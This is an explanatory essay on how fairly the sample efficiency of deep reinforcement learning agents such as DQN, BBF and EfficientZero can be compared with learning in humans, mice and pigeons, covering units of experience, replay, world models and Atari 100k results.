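# How fair it is to compare the sample counts of animal learning and deep reinforcement learning

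## Where the comparison comes from and what it is meant to show

A learner is sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance with little experience. Experience is counted in samples, and a sample may be a frame of video, an action, an hour of play, or one presentation of a task to an animal, depending on the study. Deep reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error using large neural networks, have a reputation for needing far more samples than people or animals do. In the best-known case, a program had almost 500 times as much practice at a video game as the human player and still scored less than a tenth as much. How strong such evidence is depends on what the count leaves out and on what one wants to conclude.

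### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a video game screen, and picks an action, such as a push of the joystick. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, which is a number such as the change in score. One pass through this loop is an environment step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes, and the agent learns by changing this policy to get as much total reward as possible over the long run. Taking the largest reward at every step may not achieve that, as Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*. Many algorithms therefore estimate value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on.

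The Atari agent DQN, short for deep Q-network, estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. Correct estimates satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over chance, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ, which DQN's designers set to 0.99, makes a reward count one per cent less for each step of delay. Suppose the agent had put the value of moving left at 10, then moved left, collected a reward of 1 and arrived in a situation whose best action it values at 12. The right-hand side comes to 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. The old estimate was too low, so the agent raises it a little. That correction is an update.

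In a very small problem, the agent could keep its estimates in a table with one cell for every combination of situation and action. A table does not work for screen images, because almost every image is new and the estimate for one image does not carry over to similar ones. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of several layers, which takes the image as input and returns one value for each possible action. The network's output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each update changes all of them slightly to reduce the error. In most earlier systems, engineers chose the useful features by hand, whereas a deep network can learn its own features from raw pixels.

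Deep reinforcement learning needs many samples partly because the network learns from scratch. In the standard case it starts from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, gives two further reasons. An agent with no model of its environment has to visit many situations before its estimates come near the true values, and engineers keep each change to the weights small so that training converges and generalises well.

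### What happens in a conditioning trial

In a typical conditioning experiment, a tone sounds and food arrives a few seconds later. The experimenter repeats this pairing and measures how strongly the animal anticipates food when it hears the tone. Each pairing is one trial, and the sample count is the number of trials the animal needs to reach some criterion. In this kind of experiment, the food comes whatever the animal does. In others, it depends on an action, such as pressing a lever, which is closer to the reinforcement learning loop.

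The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of conditioning, has an update of its own. Let V be how strongly the tone predicts food, R the food that actually arrives, and α a learning rate. After each trial

V ← V + α(R − V).

If R = 1, α = 0.2 and V starts at zero, V rises to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 over the first three trials and reaches about 0.89 after ten. The animal learns only to the extent that the outcome surprises it. This explains blocking, the finding that an animal that already expects food after the tone learns little about a light that the experimenter later presents with it.

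Subramanian and colleagues trace the family of methods that correct one prediction using the next, which includes DQN's update, back to the Rescorla-Wagner model. These methods work from moment to moment, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as a single event and ignores timing within it. There is also evidence from the brain, where the firing of certain dopamine neurons tracks the difference between expected and received reward, both in kind and in amount.

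An animal's trial is a much larger unit than an environment step, and a rat in its first trial can already hear, walk and recognise food, while a network with random weights can do none of these. These differences complicate the comparison of sample counts, which looks natural because animals and deep reinforcement learning agents seem to learn through similar computations.

### DQN and the games tester

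The best-known numbers come from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), the Google DeepMind paper that presented DQN. They trained the same network design on 49 Atari 2600 games, starting from random weights for each game and playing it for the equivalent of about 38 days. The only inputs were the pixels, the score, the number of available actions and the count of remaining lives. They also hired a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, with the sound off and no pausing. They rescaled the scores so that random play counted as 0% and the tester's score as 100%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games.

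Mnih and colleagues used the tester to set a scale for final scores, and other researchers compared the practice times. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) compared nearly 40 days of play with the tester's two hours. They wrote that humans and animals learn new tasks in very few trials, and attributed the gap largely to the lack of a good prior, meaning useful knowledge that the learner brings to the task. Their human figure comes from one professional games player, and they gave no count for any animal at that point, so the claim about animals rests on general knowledge of animal learning.

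The fullest use of the comparison came from the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They chose Frostbite, a game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo and must reach the finished igloo before time runs out. DQN did badly on it. By their reckoning the agent had 924 hours of play against the tester's two, and reached less than 10% of the human score. Later variants of DQN got to 83% and 96%, but slowly. One of them stood at 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, where random play gives about 1.5%. Meanwhile two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the tester's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. (This was informal, with two players who were hardly a random draw from the public,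 and they compared their single sessions with the tester's average. The gap is so large that this probably matters little.)

Lake and colleagues took the learning curves as a sign that people and DQN acquire different kinds of knowledge, learn by different mechanisms, or both. In their view, people build a model of the game's objects, causes and goals, which they can then use for new purposes. A person who can play Frostbite can also try to lose as fast as possible, or to beat a friend by only a few points, with little or no further practice, whereas DQN would need retraining. Lake and colleagues concluded that a machine meant to learn and think as people do needs an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models, and the ability to reuse parts of old knowledge in new combinations. They did not ask this of engineers with other aims. They thought deep learning could come closer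 to human learning by incorporating the abilities it lacked.

One reviewer objected that DQN and people are solving different tasks, because a person has years of experience with related problems and DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people never start from scratch and machines should not either. But if prior knowledge explains why people learn faster, the factor of 500 is no longer evidence about whose learning rule is better. The remaining dispute is over how a machine could acquire such knowledge. Lake and colleagues accepted that very large training sets might supply it, but doubted that this was realistic.

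Both the result and the argument from it are now out of date. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a later agent, BBF, averages better than human scores on Atari benchmarks after two hours of play, the same practice time the human tester had. *Reason to Play* (2026) counted the steps that players took before first winning each level of a set of games. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a reasoning model with extensive pretraining, was close to the human pattern, while a direct descendant of DQN was very far from it. The doubt about large training sets now looks mistaken, at least for games of this kind.

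### Four entries for any learner

The exchange with the reviewer shows what was missing from the count. A full account of a learner needs to include what it inherited or had built in, what it learned before encountering the task, its new interaction with the task, and the computation it uses on each sample. For the 2015 comparison, the account looks roughly like this.

| Entry | DQN, on one game | The games tester |
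|---|---|---|
| Inherited or built in | A network design suited to images; settings that the researchers tuned on five of the games | Whatever evolution supplies |
| Learned earlier | Nothing | A lifetime of seeing and acting, and probably some of these games |
| New interaction | About 38 days of play | About two hours of practice |
| Computation per sample | About eight further passes over each frame, from stored experience | Unknown |

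The famous ratio compares only the third row. DQN's first row is also not as empty as "from scratch" suggests. Mnih and colleagues chose their settings through an informal search on Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, then held them fixed. Some Atari play had therefore shaped the agent before its official practice began, and the 38 days do not include that play.

The best-known attempt to turn such an account into a definition is by the AI researcher François Chollet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalisation. On this definition, if two systems have similar prior knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that nobody knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

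Chollet also gave the difficulty of generalisation a formula. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, and H(x | y) the same length when the program has y to start from. For a task T, then,

difficulty = H(solution | best practice program) / H(solution),

where the solution is the shortest program that performs well enough in the test, and the best practice program is the shortest one that does as well as possible in practice. The result lies between 0 and 1. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is 0. If it is no help at all, the difficulty is 1. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly in general, so the formula is a way of stating the idea more than a measuring instrument. Applied to DQN, it would presumably come out low, because Mnih and colleagues tested each network on the very game it had trained on, with different random starts.

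Chollet argued that without these controls, a developer can raise a system's skill but not its intelligence, either by writing in knowledge by hand or by supplying unlimited practice. Given enough recorded play, even a lookup table that returns the stored action for the most similar past situation could master any video game. Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players after 45,000 years of play, but which ordinary players learned to beat reliably within days of its public release.

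*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet did not claim that his was the one true definition. This disagreement hardly matters for comparing sample counts, since the controls are useful whatever one calls the result. It matters more in practice that Chollet's definition has no term for computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later benchmark from the foundation he co-founded, also leaves a model's internal reasoning out of its count of actions.

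### Three uses of a sample count

People cite sample counts to support at least three different conclusions, and a count can be fair evidence for one and poor evidence for another.

Some people compare sample counts to judge how good a learning algorithm is. That requires the learners to be the same, or nearly the same, in other respects. DQN and the human tester differ far too much for this. DQN and BBF are a much better match, since both learn to play Atari games from the games themselves, though one would still want to check how much computation each uses per sample. With people and animals, it is also hard to say what counts as part of the algorithm. Chollet distinguished inherited knowledge of the world, such as the expectation that objects persist, from inherited strategies for learning. He wanted to control only for the knowledge, because he took the strategies to be the intelligence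 being tested. He admitted that the boundary is fluid, and someone who draws it elsewhere will reach a different verdict from the same data.

Others make the comparison to find out what it takes to teach one more skill. The raw ratio of sample counts is fair for this purpose. The tester's childhood learning can be left out because it doesn't have to be repeated for each new skill, whereas DQN had to start over for every game. The resources needed for each sample then matter, and they vary enormously. In Mnih and colleagues' set-up, advancing the game by a frame took much less computation than having the network choose an action, so 38 days of play was easy to collect. The same number of hours on a physical robot would be slow and expensive.

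Some also want to know how soon AI will reach a given level. A ratio like 500 is weak evidence on this, since a developer who has little of one resource can often use more of another. For example, Lake and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from 100 million games or more, against perhaps 50,000 in Lee's whole life, a disadvantage of about 2,000 to 1. It won anyway, because a computer can play Go against itself as many times as its developer wants. A poor ratio is a much better reason to expect delay where practice is scarce and no simulator exists, unless the agent can get the missing knowledge from somewhere else.

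## What counts as one sample

The 500-to-1 ratio for Frostbite compares hours of play. A researcher could just as well count frames (single pictures on the screen), environment steps, episodes (whole games from start to game over), or rewards received. The choice of unit and the decision about when to stop counting can each change the size of a gap by a large factor.

### Frames, steps and hours in DQN's run

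Mnih and colleagues wrote that they trained DQN on each game for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play. If a frame is one picture on the screen, these figures contradict each other. Atari games run at 60 pictures a second, so 50 million pictures last only 9.6 days. The paper's methods section resolves the puzzle. DQN chose an action on every fourth picture, and the emulator, the program that imitates the console, repeated that action until the next choice. The agent therefore took 50 million steps while the game went through 200 million pictures:

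200,000,000 ÷ 60 per second ≈ 3.33 million seconds ≈ 926 hours ≈ 38.6 days.

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, also puts the run at 200 million frames. (Dorner converts them to 38.6 hours, a slip for days.)

The tester's two hours contain 432,000 pictures or, at DQN's rate of 15 choices a second, 108,000 steps. In hours, pictures or steps, the ratio comes out at about 460 to 1, provided that both sides use the same unit. A reader who takes the 50 million for pictures gets 116 to 1. One who divides 200 million pictures by 108,000 steps gets about 1,850 to 1. (The later tests that allow an agent two hours of Atari play give it 100,000 steps, or 400,000 pictures, which is close to what the tester had.)

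The number of steps also depends on a choice by the engineers. If DQN had acted on every eighth picture, the same play would have contained half as many steps. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on a task that neuroscientists often give to monkeys, in which the learner reports whether dots are drifting left or right amid random noise. They ran one version at 60 steps a second and another at 180, and the trained agents behaved alike. The networks needed roughly a million steps before they began to combine evidence from successive moments. Wispinski and colleagues inferred this from accuracy above 80.3%, the most that anyone could achieve from a single moment of motion. If a trial lasts, say, two seconds, a million steps at 60 a second is about 8,300 trials,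 which is about as many as mice need to master a similar choice.

Episodes are a poor unit because their length depends on skill. A beginner who loses every life within half a minute gets through ten episodes while a good player finishes a single five-minute episode. Rewards can be much rarer than steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, DQN had a score of zero after 38 days of play, having taken 50 million steps and received almost no rewards.

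The hours of play an agent trains on also differ from the hours its training takes. Dorner reports that DQN's training took 9.5 days of computing per game. In 2019 a later DeepMind agent, MuZero, trained on 20 billion frames, the equivalent of more than ten years of play, in 12 hours.

### Where the counting stops

Mnih and colleagues decided in advance to train DQN for 38 days, and they gave the tester about two hours on every game. The ratio of 460 to 1 therefore compares how much practice each side got, which may be far from how much each needed. In Breakout, DQN finished with more than ten times the tester's score, so it had presumably matched the tester long before training ended. In Frostbite it never matched the tester, and we can't tell from the run how much longer it would have needed, or whether it would ever have caught up.

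Even the score depends on a convention. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula behind DQN's percentages:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play).

In Frostbite, random play earned about 65 points, DQN 328 and the tester 4,335. Subtracting the random score from the other two puts DQN at 6.2% of the tester's score. Lake and colleagues evidently divided by the tester's score without this subtraction, so random play gets 1.5% in their figures instead of 0%. Skipping the subtraction barely changes the percentage for a strong player, but it matters for an agent near the bottom of the scale.

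Dorner avoids the problem of budgets by fixing a level of performance and counting the samples each algorithm needs to reach it. An algorithm that needs S samples has a sample efficiency of 1/S, so halving the samples doubles the efficiency. Scores after equal practice are harder to interpret, because doubling the score may be a small improvement in one game and a large one in another.

Dorner applied this measure to published training curves, using the median normalised score over 57 Atari games. The number of frames that the best algorithm needed to match DQN halved about every 11 months. The number needed to match C51, a stronger agent from 2017, halved every 18 months, so even the rate of progress depends on the target score. The curves are also biased, because the researchers who produced them mostly wanted high final scores. Rainbow, a successor of DQN, became more than ten times as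 sample-efficient on a smaller set of games when other researchers tuned its settings for sample efficiency. The published number of samples an algorithm used may therefore be much higher than the smallest number it needed.

Some researchers keep training until the score stops rising, or until it beats the record. Between 2015 and the time of Dorner's survey, the most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion (47.6 years of play), a 450-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of frames an agent needed to match DQN fell. The larger counts don't show that deep reinforcement learning was becoming more wasteful, because the record-setters were mostly taking advantage of how easy it is to simulate more play. Dorner estimated that roughly half of the progress in top scores came from using more samples.

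### Whose experience goes into the total

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of human players, in 2019. According to a LessWrong post on the sample-efficiency gap, it first imitated human players from about 18 years of recorded games and then played against itself for 13,300 years. For this self-play, DeepMind trained a league of twelve agents side by side, with three main agents and nine that learned to exploit weaknesses in the league's players. If the 13,300 years are the league's total, each agent played about 1,100 years on average. If they are a single agent's total, the league played about 160,000 years.

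The experience needed to produce the skill includes the whole league's games, because the main agents would not have become as strong without those opponents. The games of one agent seem closer to one person's practice, because a human grandmaster also benefits from strategies that thousands of other players worked out, and nobody adds their hours to the grandmaster's. The 18 years of recorded games are also other people's experience.

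Experience used during development also usually goes uncounted. Dorner gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2. Its engineers kept changing the network during the original training, and when they retrained the final design from scratch, the run took less than a third as long. The shorter run is the better measure of the finished algorithm, but a developer with a new task should expect to need closer to the amount of experience used in the longer one.

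### Mice in a maze and mice at a wheel

Counts for animals vary by orders of magnitude too, even within one species. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each mouse free access from its cage to a dark maze for a night. The maze branched like a tree, with 63 junctions leading to 64 dead ends. At one dead end, a mouse could poke its nose into a port to get a drop of water, and the port then gave nothing for 90 seconds. Ten of the mice were thirsty. Nobody trained or handled the mice during the seven hours of recording.

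All ten thirsty mice found the water in less than 2,000 seconds. Reaching it from the entrance takes six correct turns with three options each, so a mouse choosing at random would go straight there about once in 729 attempts. Wrong turns fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten rewards, and late in the night about three quarters of the runs to the water were perfect. To check whether the mice were following a scent trail, the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four experienced animals. Three went to the correct place before trying the place where a trail would have led them, and the fourth made that mistake once.

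Ten rewards is a very small sample, but counting only rewards leaves out most of the mice's experience. They made about 2,000 decisions an hour. If each decision counts as a step, as it would for an artificial agent in the same maze, they had taken many hundreds of steps, and perhaps one or two thousand, by the time they knew the way. The unrewarded decisions probably mattered. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, again found that mice solved a complex route within a few rewards, this time in a reconfigurable three-dimensional labyrinth. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the animal builds a model of its surroundings.

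The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, trains mice on a standard two-choice task. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse with its head held still turns a small wheel to bring the patch to the centre. A correct answer earns sweetened water, and a mistake brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) used 139 mice trained on this task.

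*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) reports that mice in seven laboratories took an average of 18.4 days and 10,800 trials to become proficient. Individual mice took from three to 59 days, and from 1,000 to 43,000 trials. The averages leave out 66 of the 206 mice that started, because they never reached the standard. *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents*, a commentary, attributes the spread to differences in the animals' personalities and in how each laboratory handled them. Since mice on the same training programme differed 43-fold in the number of trials they needed, the one professional tester on the human side of the Atari comparison may not be representative of people in general.

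Rosenberg and colleagues compared the maze and wheel tasks by how much information the animal has to learn. The wheel task is a choice between two sides, which is worth at most one bit. The maze requires six choices among three options, or 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits. By their estimate, a mouse in the maze learns about ten bits from ten rewards, while a mouse at the wheel may need 5,000 rewards to learn one bit. They also estimated that the maze mouse learns 6,000 times faster, at 10 bits an hour compared with less than 1 bit a month. But that month includes the time the wheel mouse spent in its home cage. Sessions at the wheel last at most 90 minutes, so 18.4 days of training contain no more than about 28 hours. Per hour spent on the task, the gap is closer to 300.

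Part of the slowness comes from the strict definition of proficiency. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues called a mouse proficient only when it had seen patches of every contrast, including very faint ones, and had kept its errors, its bias towards one side and its contrast threshold below set limits for three sessions in a row. The same mice reached 80% correct on the easy patches after about 7,400 trials, roughly a third fewer than they needed for proficiency, so thousands of trials remain to be explained.

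The wheel task is also strange for a mouse. Mice are burrowing animals, so a maze resembles the tunnels they live in, but nothing in a mouse's earlier life connects a striped patch with a wheel. The count in bits doesn't reflect this, since it measures only how many pairings of situation and action the animal must get right. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that some of the errors may also come from curiosity. Their thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and kept exploring long after they knew the way to the water. At the wheel, a mouse can explore only by giving the wrong answer. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the fact that errors on easy trials disappear only over weeks.

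The trials at the wheel also come very fast, about one every nine seconds if 10,800 of them fit into 28 hours. Conditioning experiments suggest that an animal may learn very little from each reward when rewards come this close together.

### When time matters more than trials

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them a drop of sugar water. Some mice waited 60 seconds between trials and others 600. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, which gave the 60-second group 50 trials a day and the 600-second group six. The mice began to lick in anticipation when they heard the tone after an average of 94 trials with the 60-second wait and 8.8 with the 600-second wait. Multiplying trials by the wait gives a total time of roughly 94 minutes for the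 first group and 88 for the second. Other groups waited 30 seconds, 300 seconds or an hour.

| Wait between trials | Trials until the mouse had learned | Trials × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the wait between trials was anywhere from 30 seconds to ten minutes, mice needed about an hour and a half to learn, even if they had a tenth as many trials in that time. This pattern did not hold at a wait of one hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials but the mice needed 3.6. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has a constant learning rate α, so it predicts that all five groups would need the same number of trials.

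Mice given six trials a day with the short wait learned no faster per trial than mice given fifty, so being fresher or having more nights of sleep per trial does not seem to explain the faster learning with long waits. Burke and colleagues also kept mice in the apparatus for a further 55 minutes after their six trials, which did not help either. The brain might rehearse each reward during the long wait, giving the mouse hidden extra trials. To test this, Burke and colleagues played distracting tones about once a minute during the wait, expecting frequent events to crowd out such rehearsal, and the mice still learned in nine trials. This does not rule out rehearsal that favours rewarded events.

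The sample count also depends on whether one counts cues or rewards. When only half of the tones led to sugar water, mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number, but after 87 tones, about the same as before. The count changes again with the sign of learning used as the stopping point. In the mice with the 60-second wait, dopamine release in response to the tone appeared after 36 trials, long before licking did.

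The idea that time sets the pace of learning is much older. In 1977 John Gibbon and colleagues published data on 41 groups of pigeons that learned to peck at a light before food. The pigeons needed more trials when the light was longer, fewer when the wait between trials was longer, and the same number when both grew in proportion. The number of trials depended on the ratio of the interval between rewards to the interval between cue and reward. Gibbon and Peter Balsam found the same pattern in 1981 after combining these data with 11 other pigeon experiments. Later studies of rats and mice gave conflicting results. In *Information, certainty, and learning* (2026), Harris, Gallistel and Holmes tested 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300 and found that the number of trials again fell as the ratio rose. Doubling the ratio cut the number of trials by a bit over a third in rats, compared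 with about half in pigeons.

Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, argues that the trial is a faulty unit. In a classic experiment by Robert Rescorla, rats received shocks at random moments. To apply their learning rule to it, Rescorla and Allan Wagner had to divide the session into imaginary two-minute trials and count each one without a shock as a failure. Nothing in the experiment sets that length. With one-minute trials, the number of shocks stays the same but the number of failures more than doubles. As the trials get shorter, the probability of a shock per trial shrinks towards zero. Gallistel proposes using rates instead. Suppose an animal has spent six hours in a chamber when a noise sounds, and a shock follows one second later. The rate of shocks during the noise is 21,600 times the overall rate, and Gallistel argues that one such pairing should be enough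 for learning.

Burke and colleagues disagree with this account on one point. If the ratio of the two intervals determines how fast an animal learns, leaving out half of the rewards should not change how many rewards it needs, because both intervals double. But the number halved in their mice. They conclude that the interval between rewards matters independently of the ratio. Both sides agree that the number of trials alone does not determine how much an animal learns.

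So if each trial counts as a sample, the experimenter partly sets an animal's sample efficiency by choosing the schedule. Mice can learn the same task in nine trials or 94. The count varies even more in a comparison with an artificial agent. The mouse that learns in nine trials takes an hour and a half, which is about 80,000 steps at DQN's 15 choices a second. A fair report would give the number of rewards, the time between them and the total time. But it should not always replace trials with hours. Burke and colleagues tested simple associations, and they suspect that repetition still matters for skills that require telling similar stimuli apart or making precise movements, as the mice at the wheel do.

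## Replayed and imagined experience

An agent can learn from the same step of play many times, and it can also practise on imagined steps. Both can improve its skill without adding to its count of environment steps. Much of the progress in sample efficiency on Atari since DQN depends on one or the other, and people disagree about whether this extra practice should count when agents are compared with animals.

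### Learning again from stored steps

DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer. Each entry holds a situation, the action the agent took there, the reward, and the next situation. For every update, the agent draws 32 entries at random and corrects its value estimates for them.

An agent can learn something new from a stored step the second time it uses it, because the effect of a reward spreads back through the value estimates one step at a time. Suppose ten moves in a row lead to a single reward. At first only the estimate for the tenth move rises. The ninth move's target depends on the value of the situation it leads to, so its estimate can rise only after the tenth's has, and the eighth's only after the ninth's. An agent that used each step once and then discarded it would have to play the sequence about ten times before its estimate for the first move rose. With a buffer, it can play the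 sequence once and learn from it repeatedly.

The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per environment step. DQN had a ratio of 0.25, and BBF, the agent presented in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), had a ratio of 8. With 32 entries per batch, DQN learned from each step about eight times on average and BBF about 256 times.

Raising the replay ratio alone tends to hurt performance, because the network fits its early experience too closely and then adapts poorly to what comes later. BBF counters this with resets. Every 40,000 updates, it gives the last layers of the network new random weights and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values, then relearns from the replay buffer.

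*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes another way in which replay can go wrong. After a move that earns a reward, the next screen often looks almost the same, so raising the value of the move also raises the value of making it again. The agent then uses that second value as part of the target for the first. If it keeps replaying one such step with reward r, the estimate climbs towards

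r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

With DQN's γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 received only once ends up with a value of 100. The paper avoids this by excluding the action just taken from the target's maximum after a rewarded step.

### Practising inside a learned model

DQN and BBF are model-free, meaning that they learn how good actions are without using any prediction of what the actions will do. A model-based agent also learns a world model. It takes the current situation and an action, predicts the next situation and the reward, and corrects the prediction against what really happened. (The line isn't sharp. BBF trains its network to predict its own later representations of the game, and does much worse without this exercise, but it never uses the predictions to choose a move.)

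An agent can practise inside a world model. DreamerV3 starts from a stored situation, chooses an action with its policy, uses the model to predict the result, and repeats this for 15 steps. It then updates the policy to favour actions that led to high predicted returns. The LessWrong post on the sample-efficiency gap gives the extreme case of Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft without taking any steps in the game. Its world model was trained on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, so Dreamer 4 still relied on real experience collected by people.

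The other use is search. EfficientZero and its successor, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *EfficientZero V2*, look ahead before each move. The agent picks a few candidate actions, follows each one through the model, and spends more of its effort on the promising branches. On Atari it expands 16 imagined situations per decision. Suppose that one branch contains rewards of 0 and then 1, and ends in a situation that the network values at 10. With γ = 0.99, that branch is worth

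0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 10 ≈ 10.8.

The agent averages such estimates over the search to get a value for the starting situation. It also searches again from old entries in the buffer with its latest model, so it can learn better actions for situations it first handled badly.

An agent that learns from imagined experience learns the wrong things if its model is inaccurate, and the model's errors build up along an imagined path. Wang and colleagues suspect that DreamerV3's imagined paths, at 15 steps, are too long. Their agent uses search to compute target values only after the first 40,000 training steps, and only for older entries in the buffer. For newer entries, it relies on the rewards it actually received.

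### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of these methods is Atari 100k, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced along with their agent SimPLe. On each of 26 games, an agent starts from random weights and gets 100,000 steps (400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play).

Researchers normalise the scores as Mnih and colleagues did, but write the tester's level as 1 instead of 100%. "Superhuman" on this test therefore means better than somebody with about two hours of practice. The reference scores are fixed, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for the 26 games, from Pong (random −20.7, human 14.6) to Private Eye (random 24.9, human 69,571.3). *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average of human world records at 1,230 on the normalised scale, presumably because a few games have very high records.

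A plain average over games is misleading for the same reason. EfficientZero V2 scores almost 14 times the human level on Breakout, which raises its average enough to hide many failures on other games. Many researchers therefore prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools all runs on all games, drops the best and worst quarters, and averages the rest.

| Agent | Year | Learned world model | Median | IQM | Games above the human score (of 26) |
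|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Yes, for practice | 0.14 | about 0.23 | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes, for search | 1.09 | 1.02 | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | No | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes, for search | 1.29 | about 1.26 | 15 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | Yes, for practice | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Q-learning with controlled bootstrapping | 2026 | No | 1.05 | 1.07 | 14 |

The two figures marked "about" are rough calculations from average scores per game. The same calculation gives BBF 1.08, against its published 1.045, so it is good enough for a comparison. (It also gives EfficientZero V2 a median of 1.23, slightly less than Wang and colleagues printed.)

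EfficientZero was the first agent to reach human level on this test, two years after SimPLe fell far short. BBF also reached human level, without a world model and with at most a quarter of EfficientZero's computing time. On the game Frostbite, DQN reached 6% of the human level after 38 days of play, while BBF reached 54% in under two hours.

Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF performed about as well after 100,000 steps as DQN did after 50 million. That 500-fold difference is the same size as the famous gap between DQN and the tester, but neither BBF nor DQN had any earlier experience of the world. To check whether BBF's performance depended on tuning to the 26 games, they also ran it on 29 other Atari games. Those were much harder, but BBF still matched DQN on them.

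Progress since 2024 has been slight. *Simulus* (2025) reported an IQM of 0.990 for an agent that practises in a world model. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a component that predicts which parts of the screen are about to change, and their agent, EASimulus, reached 1.004. But they got only 0.913 when they reran the original Simulus, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. For fairness, they also excluded search-based agents from the comparison. The highest IQM reported in the 2025 and 2026 papers covered here is 1.070, in the last row of the table, and that paper did not compare its agent with EfficientZero V2 either. By the rough calculation above, EfficientZero V2, from 2024, is still ahead.

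Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their value estimates, using a replay ratio of 2 to save computation. The IQM rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but this took about eight times as much computation. A single network of roughly the same total size took 14 times as much computation as BBF and scored lower, at 0.72.

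### Where the agents still fall short

EfficientZero V2 scores below the human level on 11 of the 26 games. Other agents do better on some of these. In Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across a busy road, EfficientZero V2 never scores, while BBF reaches 86% of the human level. On Private Eye, Seaquest, Amidar and Alien, no agent in these papers' Atari 100k tables reached a fifth of the human level. The gap is largest on Private Eye, where EfficientZero V2 scores 100 points and the human score is nearly 70,000.

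The LessWrong post attributes the difficulty to long horizons, rare rewards and the need to explore. This explanation fits Private Eye, where the player drives around a city looking for clues and stolen goods. It fits Alien and Amidar less well, because these maze games give small rewards all the time. In all four games, a high score may depend on playing for a long time without a fatal mistake, and an agent that dies early never collects the experience it needs to learn the later part. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine has to surface for air repeatedly.

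More play helps a lot in some of these cases. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports scores after 200 million frames, 500 times the Atari 100k allowance. Its agent Wayfarer scored about 40,000 on Private Eye, and DreamerV3 did about as well, while DQN and two of its successors stayed below 200. On Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer scored 5,108 points, exceeding the human score of 4,753.

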